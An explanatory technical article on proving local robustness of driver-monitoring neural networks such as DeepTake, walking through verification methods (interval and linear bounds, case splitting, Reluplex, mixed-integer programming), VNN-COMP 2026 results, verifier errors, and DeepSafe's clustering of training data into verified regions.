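# Verifying the robustness of driver-monitoring neural networks and lowering confidence outside verified input regions

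## What a driver-monitoring network does and what its errors cost

A driver-monitoring system uses sensors in a car to estimate whether the person in the driver's seat is paying attention and could take over the driving. Many recent systems rely on a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples how to classify sensor readings, for example as "attentive" or "inattentive". These networks make mistakes, which nobody can find by inspecting the learned numbers. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a program behaves. With it, engineers can prove before the car goes on sale that, for some regions of possible sensor readings, the network's classification stays the same throughout the region. On the road, the system can then assign lower confidence to classifications of readings outside those regions.

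### The driver's job under partial and conditional automation

SAE International's standard J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road constantly and remains responsible. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all of the driving under certain conditions. The driver may then read or use a phone, but must still respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume manual control. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021), in *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, quote the standard as requiring a Level 2 driver to "supervise the driving automation system" and a Level 3 driver to be "receptive" to requests.

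At Level 2 the system has to detect whether the driver is watching the road now. At Level 3 the driver may legitimately be looking at a tablet, so the system has to predict whether, how soon and how well the driver would respond to a takeover request made at that moment.

People are poor at both jobs. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that long passive monitoring lowers vigilance and slows takeovers. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in June 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h, provides a fallback, called a minimum-risk manoeuvre, for when the driver does not respond. In practice the car stops, possibly in a live motorway lane, so Calinescu and colleagues treat the manoeuvre as a last resort.

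Most driver monitoring uses cameras to record gaze direction, head position, eyelid closure and yawning. These signals suit the drowsiness and distraction warnings that European rules now require in new cars, but a camera can miss a distracted driver whose eyes are on the road. Azimi and colleagues note that heart rate and skin conductance can change with a driver's readiness even when visible behaviour does not. This is the argument for combining many sensors. However, Rezaei and Azarmi (2025), in *Driver-Net*, doubt that systems dependent on wearable sensors can scale to ordinary cars.

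### DeepTake

Safe-SCAD, a project of the universities of York and Virginia and Carnegie Mellon University, built a many-sensor predictor and then applied formal analysis to it. The University of York's *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)* page gives the aim as handing control back to a human safely, which requires some measure of what that human is aware of. The predictor is DeepTake, which Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020), in *DeepTake*, trained on 21 input features:

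| Source | Features |
|---|---|
| Eye-tracking glasses | gaze position, pupil size, and three measures of where and how long the eyes rest |
| Heart-rate sensor | three measures of variation between beats |
| Skin-conductance sensor | number and height of peaks |
| Questionnaire | gender, perceived workload, perceived stress |
| Secondary task | talking, using a phone, reading or doing arithmetic |
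| Vehicle | distances to the left lane, right lane and hazard; steering angle; two pedal angles; speed |

The readings cover only the ten seconds before a takeover request. Three networks with the same internal design each use them to make a different prediction. The first predicts takeover intention, which is whether the driver will respond at all. The second predicts whether takeover time will be under 2.6 seconds, 2.6 to 6.1 seconds, or over 6.1 seconds. The third predicts takeover quality, which has three classes based on how far the car moves sideways when the driver swerves around an obstacle.

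Pakdamanian and colleagues collected the data in a simulator with a gaming steering wheel, pedals and a 30-inch monitor. They recruited 20 people aged 18 to 30 through their university and dropped three because of lost or missing data. Each participant went through 45 takeover events on a sunny rural highway with no surrounding traffic. Of every 15 events, six were correct alarms, six were false alarms, and three were hazards with no alarm. The researchers report about 2 million observations, but each event contributes 2,560 of them, so the dataset covers 765 takeover events from 17 young drivers.

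DeepTake classified takeover intention correctly in 96% of cases, takeover time in 93% and takeover quality in 83%. The best of six conventional machine-learning methods reached 92%, 73% and 82% on the same data, so the neural network's advantage is large only for takeover time. When the researchers split takeover time into five classes, average accuracy fell to 77%. These results come from a simulator, and the 2021 conference paper lists the simulator's simplicity and the lack of real-world data among its limitations.

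Accuracies reported for newer predictors are as high or higher, but usually for a different task. Rezaei and Azarmi's Driver-Net uses three cameras and no wearables. They tested it on 30 drivers in a far more realistic simulator at the University of Leeds, with a real Jaguar inside a moving dome. The headline accuracy is 95.8%, although the paper's tables give 95.1% on the test set and 95.4% in cross-validation (repeated training and testing on different portions of the data). Driver-Net classifies drivers only as "ready" or "not ready". Its reference labels are also more subjective. Two experts watched each clip and judged whether the driver looked ready, whereas DeepTake's labels record what drivers went on to do.

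The driver's state may explain only part of how a takeover goes. Azimi and colleagues compared takeovers for a pedestrian and for a crash scene, with drivers who were doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The type of hazard affected the takeover more than the secondary task did, and manoeuvres were longer and more variable for pedestrians. DeepTake's inputs include the distance to a hazard but not its type. *Predicting Driver Takeover Decisions in Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, a study of planned takeovers at freeway exits, suggests that models of emergency takeovers may not apply when drivers have no time pressure.

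### From sensor readings to a class

DeepTake is a classifier, a function that assigns every input one class from a fixed list. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, write this as

f : ℝᵈ → {1, 2, …, K},

meaning that d numbers go in and one of K classes comes out. For DeepTake's takeover time, d is 21 (if each feature enters as a single number) and K is 3.

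Between input and output sit three hidden layers of 23, 14 and 8 units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a learned weight, adds the results together with a learned constant, and obtains a sum z. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes z on if it is positive and otherwise passes on zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

This rule makes proofs difficult because units can switch between "positive" and "zero". As long as none of them switches, the scores that the last layer computes are a linear function of the inputs, which is easy to analyze mathematically. DeepTake has 45 such units, which allows up to 2⁴⁵ on-off patterns, about 35 trillion, although many of them may never occur. It is still a tiny network, with roughly a thousand learned numbers. The best version of Driver-Net has over 2.7 million, and proofs about networks of that size are much harder to obtain.

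The last layer computes one raw score per class, and a formula known as softmax turns these into positive class scores that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax converts raw scores of 2, 1 and −1, for example, to about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The network outputs the class with the highest score, here the first. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues warn that such scores are typically poor estimates of the true probabilities, so a score of 0.705 may not mean a 70.5% chance of being right. Correcting the scores takes a separate step called calibration.

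A proof about "similar" inputs also needs a measure of similarity, usually a distance between the two lists of numbers. DeepTake's features come in metres, degrees, milliseconds and questionnaire points, so the researchers first rescale them. For most features, they subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, the typical spread around that average. If two rescaled inputs differ by 0.3 in one feature, by 0.4 in another and agree in the rest, their Euclidean distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Another common measure takes only the largest single difference, here 0.4. A network is locally robust at an input if it gives the same class to every input within a chosen distance ε of it. This makes intuitive sense for speed or pupil size, but less for the secondary task, since there is nothing halfway between reading and texting.

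### Two kinds of error

A driver-monitoring network can classify an inattentive driver as attentive. The car then issues no alert, so a driver who is reading, for example, may keep reading, and the problem stays hidden until a takeover request arrives. Suppose the network predicts a takeover within 2.6 seconds but the driver needs more than 6.1. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 58 metres in the 3.5 seconds between those times. The result is an emergency stop in traffic if the automated system can still stop safely, and possibly a collision if it cannot.

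The opposite error is to classify an attentive driver as inattentive. The car then sounds a buzzer, vibrates the seat or slows down for no reason. Each needless alert does little harm, but Pakdamanian and colleagues cite evidence that frequent alarms startle drivers and raise their stress. Designers therefore can't avoid the first error by always treating drivers as inattentive. Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher weigh risk against driver nuisance and progress with the journey in their design.

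A single accuracy figure counts both errors equally and depends on how common each class is in the data. For example, the experts labelled 654 of Driver-Net's 1,620 video samples "ready". By the paper's percentages, about 613 of those went into training, which leaves about 41 among the 398 samples in the test set. A program that always answered "not ready" would therefore score about 90% on that test set. The cross-validation result is more informative, because "not ready" makes up only 60% of the full dataset. An earlier model in *Predicting takeover performance* reached 84.3% accuracy but an F1-score of only 64.0%. The F1-score combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds, so a model cannot get a high F1-score by favouring the most common class.

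An accuracy figure, even one broken down by class, summarizes past predictions, but the car has to decide whether to rely on the current one. If DeepTake made a prediction every ten seconds and its 93% accuracy for takeover time carried over to the road, about 25 of its 360 predictions in an hour would be wrong, and the accuracy figure would not identify which ones. The errors would probably be spread unevenly. In the simulator they were most frequent in the middle class of takeover time, and on the road they might cluster around drivers and situations unlike those in the training data.

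Some predictions are more reliable than others, and a car can sometimes identify which. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues tested this on a simulated mobile robot whose network predicts collisions. They checked whether the network's calibrated score for its chosen class was at least 0.8. For one of the two classes, the network was right about 95% of the time when the input passed the check and about 50% of the time when it failed, a gap that isn't visible in the overall average. The check is statistical and proves nothing about the network, but the result shows how much a car could gain from identifying its less reliable predictions.

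Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher considered DeepTake accurate enough for the Safe-SCAD design only because they intended it for cars that can keep themselves safe without the driver, by stopping if necessary. They also planned not to trust every prediction. In *Combined verification*, Calinescu describes the general idea as reacting confidently to trustworthy outputs and conservatively to the rest.

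Before deployment, engineers prove that the network assigns the same class to every input within each of certain regions. During driving, a run-time check flags any input outside those regions. The software then gives less weight to the network's prediction for that input, for instance by lowering the driver's estimated attention level, and a controller uses the result to choose alerts or reduce speed. Someone must also judge whether the proofs, together with test data that so far come largely from simulators, are good enough to justify relying on the system on public roads.

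## Proving that a prediction holds around one input

The simplest of these proofs concerns one recorded input, a single set of sensor readings. An engineer notes the class that the network gives it and runs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that all similar readings get the same class. If the verifier fails, it returns either a counterexample (similar readings that get a different class) or no answer.

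### Robustness and sensitivity

Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe several properties of this kind. Their example is a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. Write x for the recorded input, x′ for a similar one, f for the classifier and ‖x′ − x‖ for the distance between the two inputs. Local robustness with perturbation radius ε means that

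f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In practice, verifiers work with the raw scores from the last layer. Softmax never changes the order of those scores, so the verifier can skip it. If the network gives x the class c, robustness requires

z_c(x′) − z_j(x′) > 0 for every other class j and every such x′.

Each difference is a margin. DeepTake's takeover-time network has three classes, so the verifier has two margins to check.

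This definition does not depend on the driver's true state, so a network that always output "fast" would be perfectly robust. If a network labels a slow driver "fast", a robustness proof at that input shows only that it makes the same mistake for all similar readings.

Targeted robustness rules out one particular wrong answer, t:

f(x′) ≠ t for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

In Grese and Pasareanu's example, the prediction for an input labelled "fast" must never change to "slow". It can change to "medium", so this property is easier to satisfy than local robustness and may hold over a larger radius. The verifier has to show that at every x′ some other class, not necessarily the same one each time, scores higher than "slow". This property guards against needless alerts. For a takeover, labelling a slow driver "fast" is more dangerous, and an engineer can check for that mistake by swapping the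 two labels in the formula.

Sensitivity concerns one feature at a time. The verifier holds all the others at their recorded values and lets feature i vary by up to δ:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every j ≠ i.

The asymmetric form has separate limits for decreases and increases:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever xᵢ − δ⁻ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δ⁺ and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every j ≠ i.

Suppose a prediction changes if the car's speed rises by 2 km/h but stays the same if it falls by 20 km/h. The symmetric test gives a limit of 2 km/h in both directions, which hides the difference. Grese and Pasareanu suggest that the asymmetric test can expose biases in a network, and that a small δ can indicate an important feature. However, a small δ doesn't necessarily mean the feature is important, because δ depends on how the engineer scaled the feature and may be quite different at another input.

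An engineer can find the largest safe radius by repeating the query and halving the remaining range each time. This works because a proof at one radius covers all smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at all larger ones. Ten queries narrow a range of width 1 to about 0.001.

Grese and Pasareanu wrote a formal analysis of a driver-response predictor in 2021 with Pakdamanian, DeepTake's lead author, and based this guidance on it. The guidance explains the method but gives none of the resulting radii, so readers can't tell from it which of DeepTake's 21 features could most easily change a prediction.

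### What counts as a similar driver

All these properties depend on the chosen distance. For most of DeepTake's rescaled features, ε = 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. If the training data had standard deviations of 10 km/h for speed and 5 degrees for steering angle, the verifier would check changes of up to 1 km/h in speed and half a degree in steering angle.

The rescaling reflects how much 17 young drivers varied in a simulator. It has little to do with how wrong the sensors might be. An eye tracker could easily be off by more than a tenth of a standard deviation, while a steering sensor might be far more precise. It therefore makes sense to give each feature its own limit,

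|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ,

and to base εᵢ on the sensor's accuracy or on how much the reading normally changes from one moment to the next.

Limits of this kind describe a box, whereas a limit on Euclidean distance describes a ball. A ball is harder to handle because its boundary is curved and many verifiers expect linear constraints. With many features, the ball is also much smaller than the box of the same radius. With 21 features, for example, the corners of a box of radius ε are at a Euclidean distance of √21 ε, or about 4.6ε, from the centre. A proof for the box also covers the ball, which fills only a small fraction of the box.

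Categorical features need separate treatment. If the software codes gender as 0 or 1, a radius of 0.1 around 0 includes the value 0.1, which no questionnaire could produce. The engineer should fix such a feature at its recorded value:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every categorical feature i.

To cover other values, the engineer runs a separate query for each combination. Two gender codes and four secondary tasks, for example, make eight queries, and the prediction is robust across all eight combinations only if the verifier proves the same class in every query. The engineer can also cut the box off at the physical limits of numerical features, since a pedal angle, for instance, cannot be negative.

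Even after these corrections, the box contains readings that no driver would produce. For example, DeepTake uses three measures of heart-rate variation that are all calculated from the same heartbeats, so they can't vary independently. A proof that covers impossible combinations is still valid for the possible ones, but a counterexample is less informative because it might be a combination that never occurs.

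### Interval bounds

A network with two scaled features and two ReLU units is small enough to verify by hand. Let its margin, the score for "attentive" minus the score for "inattentive", be

m = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The class is "attentive" when m is positive. At the input (0.3, 0.6), the two units receive −0.3 and −0.1, so both output zero and m = 0.5. Each feature can now move up or down by at most ε.

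The cheapest method is to replace every number with a range and carry the ranges through the network. At ε = 0.25, x₁ lies between 0.05 and 0.55, and x₂ between 0.35 and 0.85. The calculation then goes as follows:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.05 − 0.85 = −0.8 and 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.2, so the first ReLU gives at most 0.2.
- x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between 0.05 + 0.35 − 1 = −0.6 and 0.55 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.4, so the second ReLU gives at most 0.4.
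- m is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.1.

A lower bound of −0.1 proves nothing about the class, since m could be positive or negative. For any ε above 0.15 the same calculation gives

m ≥ 0.5 − (2ε − 0.3) − (2ε − 0.1) = 0.9 − 4ε,

which is positive only when ε is below 0.225.

The bound is too pessimistic because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. The first ReLU reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is at its minimum of 0.35, while the second reaches 0.4 only when x₂ is at its maximum of 0.85. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units receive the same x₂, and in a deep network the resulting looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

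### Linear bounds

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If the number t entering a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU's graph stays below the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l) / (u − l).

At ε = 0.25 this gives

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0.2(x₁ − x₂) + 0.16,
ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) ≤ 0.4(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.24.

Substituting both lines into the margin yields

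m ≥ 0.5 − 0.6x₁ − 0.2x₂.

The two x₂ terms have opposite signs and partly cancel, which interval arithmetic does not account for. The right-hand side is lowest at (0.55, 0.85), where it equals 0. That is better than −0.1 but still just short of a proof. In general, the linear bound is 0.75 − 3ε, so it proves robustness for any ε below 0.25.

In deeper networks, a verifier also needs lines that run below the ReLU and has some freedom in choosing their slopes. CROWN, a widely used method, traces such lines back from the output to the input. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. Neither method would improve the result here, because the two-unit example needs only upper lines, and the upper lines already used are the best available.

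### Exact search

An exact method splits the problem according to which ReLUs are on. Within each case the margin is a linear function, so the verifier can find its minimum exactly. Two units make four cases:

| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Margin | Lowest value at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not positive | not positive | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| positive | not positive | 0.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.3 |
| not positive | positive | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 |
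| positive | positive | 1.5 − 2x₁ | 0.4 |

The lowest margin anywhere in the box is 0.1, at (0.55, 0.85), so the class is "attentive" throughout. Once ε is large enough to switch on the second unit, the lowest margin is 0.6 − 2ε, so the network is robust for every ε below 0.3. At ε = 0.35 the box includes a counterexample at (0.65, 0.95), where m = 0.5 − 0 − 0.6 = −0.1.

| Method | Proves robustness for ε below | Lower bound at ε = 0.24 | Lower bound at ε = 0.25 |
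|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.225 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Linear bounds | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Case splitting | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The same example shows why single-feature results cannot replace a test of all features together. If only x₁ moves, it can rise by almost 0.45 or fall by any amount without changing the class. If only x₂ moves, it can rise by almost 0.6 or fall by almost 0.8. When both move, the limit for each drops to 0.3. An engineer with only the single-feature results might think that a change of 0.4 in each feature was safe.

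With case splitting, each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, up to 35 trillion for DeepTake. A verifier can usually skip most of them, because interval bounds show that many units never switch between on and off within a small region. In the example, both units stay off for any ε below 0.05, which leaves a single case.

The verifier can also use branch and bound, which splits only some of the remaining units and uses linear bounds for the rest. At ε = 0.25, splitting the first unit is enough. The linear bound is then 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof with two cases instead of four. Splitting the second unit first is less effective because the line for the first unit still gives a bound of 0 in one half. Choosing which unit to split next is a large part of designing a fast verifier.

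Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, delays splitting in another way. It looks for a counterexample, here a point in the box with m ≤ 0, and at first treats each ReLU's input and output as unrelated. It might start from (0.3, 0.6) with ReLU outputs of 0.2 and 0.3, which make m equal 0. Those outputs are wrong because both units receive negative numbers at that point and should output 0. Reluplex repairs one mismatch at a time with a version of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only when repeated repairs fail. If the constraints contradict each other in every case, no counterexample exists and the property holds. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex and the tool that Grese and Pasareanu name in their guidance, combines this kind of search with tighter bounds.

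Mixed-integer programming expresses the same cases as an optimisation problem. For a ReLU with input t between l and u and output y, the engineer adds a variable d, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ t − l(1 − d).

If d is 0, these constraints force y to be 0 and t to be at most 0. If d is 1, they force y to equal t. A general-purpose solver can then minimise the margin. It usually starts by letting d take fractional values, which gives the same upper line as the previous method, and then splits into the cases d = 0 and d = 1 wherever the result is too loose.

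### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

A verifier is sound if every property that it claims to have proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. Case splitting is sound and complete, at least when the verifier does its arithmetic exactly. Testing nearby inputs, however many, is neither sound nor complete, but it is often the quickest way to find a counterexample.

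The number −0.1 appeared twice in the example, with different meanings. At ε = 0.25, it was a lower bound from interval arithmetic. No input in the box has a margin that low, and the bound does not show whether the prediction holds throughout the box. At ε = 0.35, it was the actual margin at (0.65, 0.95), which proves that the prediction does not hold throughout the larger box.

After a timeout, too, the network may be robust at that input, but the verifier did not have time to prove it. An engineer will underestimate the network's robustness by counting timeouts as failures and overestimate it by leaving them out of the statistics. For use in a car, the cautious choice is to treat the input as unverified at that radius and use the largest radius with a proof. A counterexample is more informative because it gives the engineer a specific set of readings, and the engineer can check whether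 a driver could produce them. Grese and Pasareanu suggest retraining the network on counterexamples to make it more robust.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

The best public evidence comes from an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems and on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 problem sets in the main track, with 3,373 queries in total. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 problem sets in the previous edition's main track.

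The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The sizes of the networks and the time limits vary enormously. One image classifier has 138 million learned numbers, though some of its queries alter only a single pixel. The time limit ranges from 20 seconds per query to an average of 20 minutes. Five of the problem sets give an idea of the range:

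| Task of the network | Learned numbers | Inputs | Time limit per query | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s on average | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | about 350 s on average | 62 of 62 |
| Small-image classification (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s on average | 152 of 180 |
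| Image classification with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |

DeepTake has about a thousand learned numbers, which would make it one of the smallest networks in the table, so a current verifier should be able to check small regions around its inputs without much difficulty. It is harder to predict how a verifier would do on larger regions, partly because DeepTake has 21 inputs and the two smallest networks in the table have at most six. Driver-Net has 2.7 million learned numbers, which is in the range of the last row, where even the best tool left a fifth of the queries unsolved. That result somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the α,β-CROWN team, which contributed this problem set, had removed the queries that basic linear bounds could prove.

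Verifiers have improved considerably on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Katz and colleagues first tested Reluplex on its properties. Verification then took anywhere from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds and a search for counterexamples but never splits cases, solved only 92, which gives a rough idea of how much case splitting contributes.

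A query counts as solved even when the answer is a counterexample. The tools did well on the CORA set, but 127 of the 152 queries they solved ended in a counterexample, showing that the network was not robust around that input. The set includes networks with ordinary training and networks trained to be robust. DeepTake's developers trained it for accuracy, and nothing guarantees that its predictions hold over a useful radius.

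Some networks remain hard to verify even after training meant to make verification easier. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a problem set to the 2026 competition, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries for six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries timed out overall, and 14% did for one network. He chose 60 queries on these networks for the competition, deliberately including many slow ones, and the best tool solved 38.

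### Errors in the verifiers themselves

Verifiers have bugs, and the worst kind produces a false proof, because an engineer would then trust a region that contains a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for five other tools. Incorrect results include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

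A clean record in the competition is limited evidence that a tool's proofs are sound, because for most queries nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a claimed proof stands unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, only samples inputs and searches around the most promising ones. Its developer acknowledges that its claims of robustness are unsound, yet it received credit for 115 of them on ACAS Xu. SobolBox had not proved any of these claims, though they were probably true, since other tools had proved 139 properties in the same set.

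Two of the problem sets test for false proofs more directly. One consists of 100 small networks converted from logic puzzles with known answers. The other, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers model networks as calculating with exact real numbers, whereas computers round after almost every step. Near the point where two classes tie, the rounded calculation may give a different class from the exact one. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so judges could in principle accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the network's output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool gets full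 points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof.

The car's processor may also round differently from the computer that ran the verifier. A sensible precaution is to require the margin to exceed a small positive number instead of zero. In the two-feature example, requiring a margin of at least 0.01 lowers the largest safe radius only from 0.3 to 0.295. If the network is small, engineers can also run several independent verifiers on every query.

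Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, strengthens the case for independent checks. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It solved 3,108 queries in the main track with no recorded errors, but few people would want to certify a car based on code that an AI system largely wrote. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, requiring each verifier to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check. The origin of the verifier's code would then matter much less, because the checker can be far simpler than the verifier and therefore easier to trust.

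The number of inputs is a more practical obstacle for driver monitoring. DeepTake's dataset contains about 2 million observations. At ten queries per observation and one second per query, finding a safe radius for each would take a single machine about 230 days. This would produce 2 million small regions, many of them overlapping, with no guarantee for a new driver whose readings fell between them. Grese and Pasareanu therefore propose grouping similar inputs with the same label and verifying a larger region around the centre of each group.

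## Building verified regions from the training data

The grouping method comes from *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017). A useful classifier can't always give similar inputs the same class, because its answer has to change somewhere between a fast driver and a slow one, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be extremely close together. *DeepSafe* therefore uses the training data to find regions that probably lie away from such boundaries, then runs a verifier on each region.

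### Label-guided k-means

K-means is a standard method for sorting data points into k clusters. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Ordinary k-means ignores labels, so a cluster may contain both fast and slow drivers. Gopinath and colleagues use the labels to decide which clusters to split further:

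1. Set k to the number of different labels in the data and run k-means.
2. Keep every cluster whose points all have the same label.
3. Run k-means again on each mixed cluster separately, with k equal to the number of different labels in it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no mixed clusters remain.

In a small example with six drivers and one rescaled feature, the fast drivers are at 0 and 1, and the slow drivers are at 2, 8, 9 and 10. Running k-means with k = 2 first gives the clusters {0, 1, 2} and {8, 9, 10}. The second cluster contains only slow drivers, so it isn't split again. The first is mixed and must be split, and the result depends on the starting centres. If these are the class averages, 0.5 and 2, k-means returns {0, 1} and {2}. If they are 0 and 1, it returns {0} and {1, 2}. The cluster {1, 2} is still mixed, and splitting it leaves three clusters of one point each.

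Clustering cannot separate two identical inputs with different labels, so the software needs a rule for setting them aside. Categorical values such as "reading" and "texting" have no meaningful average, so the engineer can cluster the data separately for each combination of categories.

Each finished cluster has n points x₁, …, xₙ, a shared label l, a centre c and a radius r:

c = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n,
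r = (‖x₁ − c‖ + … + ‖xₙ − c‖) / n.

Each region's radius is the average distance of the cluster's points from its centre. Gopinath and colleagues prefer the average to the maximum because the outer parts of a cluster often contain few points and may belong to another class. Using the average leaves some training data outside the regions. For example, the cluster {8, 9, 10} has its centre at 9 and an average distance of 2/3, so its region runs from about 8.33 to 9.67 and excludes 8 and 10.

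DeepSafe assumes that every input within r of c truly belongs to class l. The verifier cannot check this because it has access only to the network, not to the drivers' actual states. The assumption is more plausible when many points lie close together, so Gopinath and colleagues rank clusters by density, n/r, and ignore the sparse ones.

### From a cluster to a verified region

For each class j other than l, the verifier searches for an input x with

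‖x − c‖ ≤ r and z_j(x) ≥ z_l(x),

where z_j and z_l are the network's raw scores for the two classes. If no such input exists for any j, the network predicts l throughout the region. Gopinath and colleagues start with the class that has the second-highest score at the centre, since it is the most likely to yield a counterexample, and their verifier usually finds a counterexample faster than it completes a proof.

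The original method tests each cluster at one radius, but Grese and Pasareanu look for the largest radius around the centre that the verifier can prove. If the query fails at r, the engineer can search smaller radii by repeated halving, as for a single input. The engineer then records the centre, the proved radius and the class. If the network misclassifies the centre, the proved radius is zero.

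Two verified regions with different classes cannot overlap, because the network assigns each input only one class. If clusters with different classes overlap before verification, at least one of them has to shrink.

The choice of distance can make a verified region much smaller than the cluster. Gopinath and colleagues clustered their aircraft data by Euclidean distance, but their verifier, Reluplex, could not handle the curved boundary of a Euclidean ball. They instead verified the region within the same radius in Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in all features. That region always lies inside the ball (the paper reverses the inequality, but its conclusion is right). It fills about 5% of the ball with five inputs, but would fill only about three trillionths with DeepTake's 21. An engineer who wants to cover the whole ball can verify the box around it, although that query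 is harder and more likely to fail.

### Results for aircraft, digits and takeover times

Gopinath and colleagues first tried DeepSafe on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They grouped about 2.66 million labelled inputs into 7,100 clusters with several points and 146 with only one. They ran Reluplex on the 40 densest clusters for up to 12 hours each. It proved 18 safe against all wrong classes and found counterexamples in six. For nine others it ruled out some of the wrong classes but ran out of time on the rest, and for three it finished none of the queries. The paper does not account for the other four.

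The method did much worse on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 inputs per image. The 60,000 training images formed 4,524 clusters with several images and 3,029 with only one. Reluplex found counterexamples in all ten of the densest clusters. In eight of them it found one for every wrong digit, so those clusters lacked even targeted robustness. Dense training data therefore don't guarantee that a network behaves consistently nearby.

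The Safe-SCAD team applied the method to DeepTake's takeover-time network, starting from 150 clusters instead of one per class, and compared several ways of choosing the starting centres. Centroid initialisation, which starts from averages of data points, left 5,917 regions with a single point, while the other methods left more than 9,000. As the six-driver example shows, poorly chosen starting centres can needlessly split a group of similar drivers.

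Even 5,917 is a lot, given that only 2% of the ACAS Xu clusters had a single point. That figure is probably low because the ACAS Xu labels come from a systematic set of rules for avoiding collisions. Human reaction times are much noisier. Two drivers with nearly identical readings can fall on opposite sides of the 2.6-second threshold, and the algorithm keeps splitting until it has separated them. A single point has an average distance of zero from its centre, so the verifier has no initial region to check. The engineer can still look for a safe radius around the point, but this is the local robustness check that clustering was meant to improve on.

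### Why some inputs remain unverified

An input can lie outside all verified regions because of a counterexample, a timeout or a lack of training data. The engineer should record which cause applies, because each has a different remedy.

After finding a counterexample, the engineer should first check whether the readings could occur in practice. For ACAS Xu, the network's developers suggested looking for counterexamples that had the same intruder heading and the same speeds for both aircraft as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. Gopinath and colleagues fixed those three values and repeated the search in two slices of each of the six clusters. They found no counterexamples in two clusters and valid ones in the other four. The experts confirmed that these four were errors but considered them minor borderline cases. Because the search covered only two slices of each cluster,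 the two clusters with no counterexamples could still contain some elsewhere.

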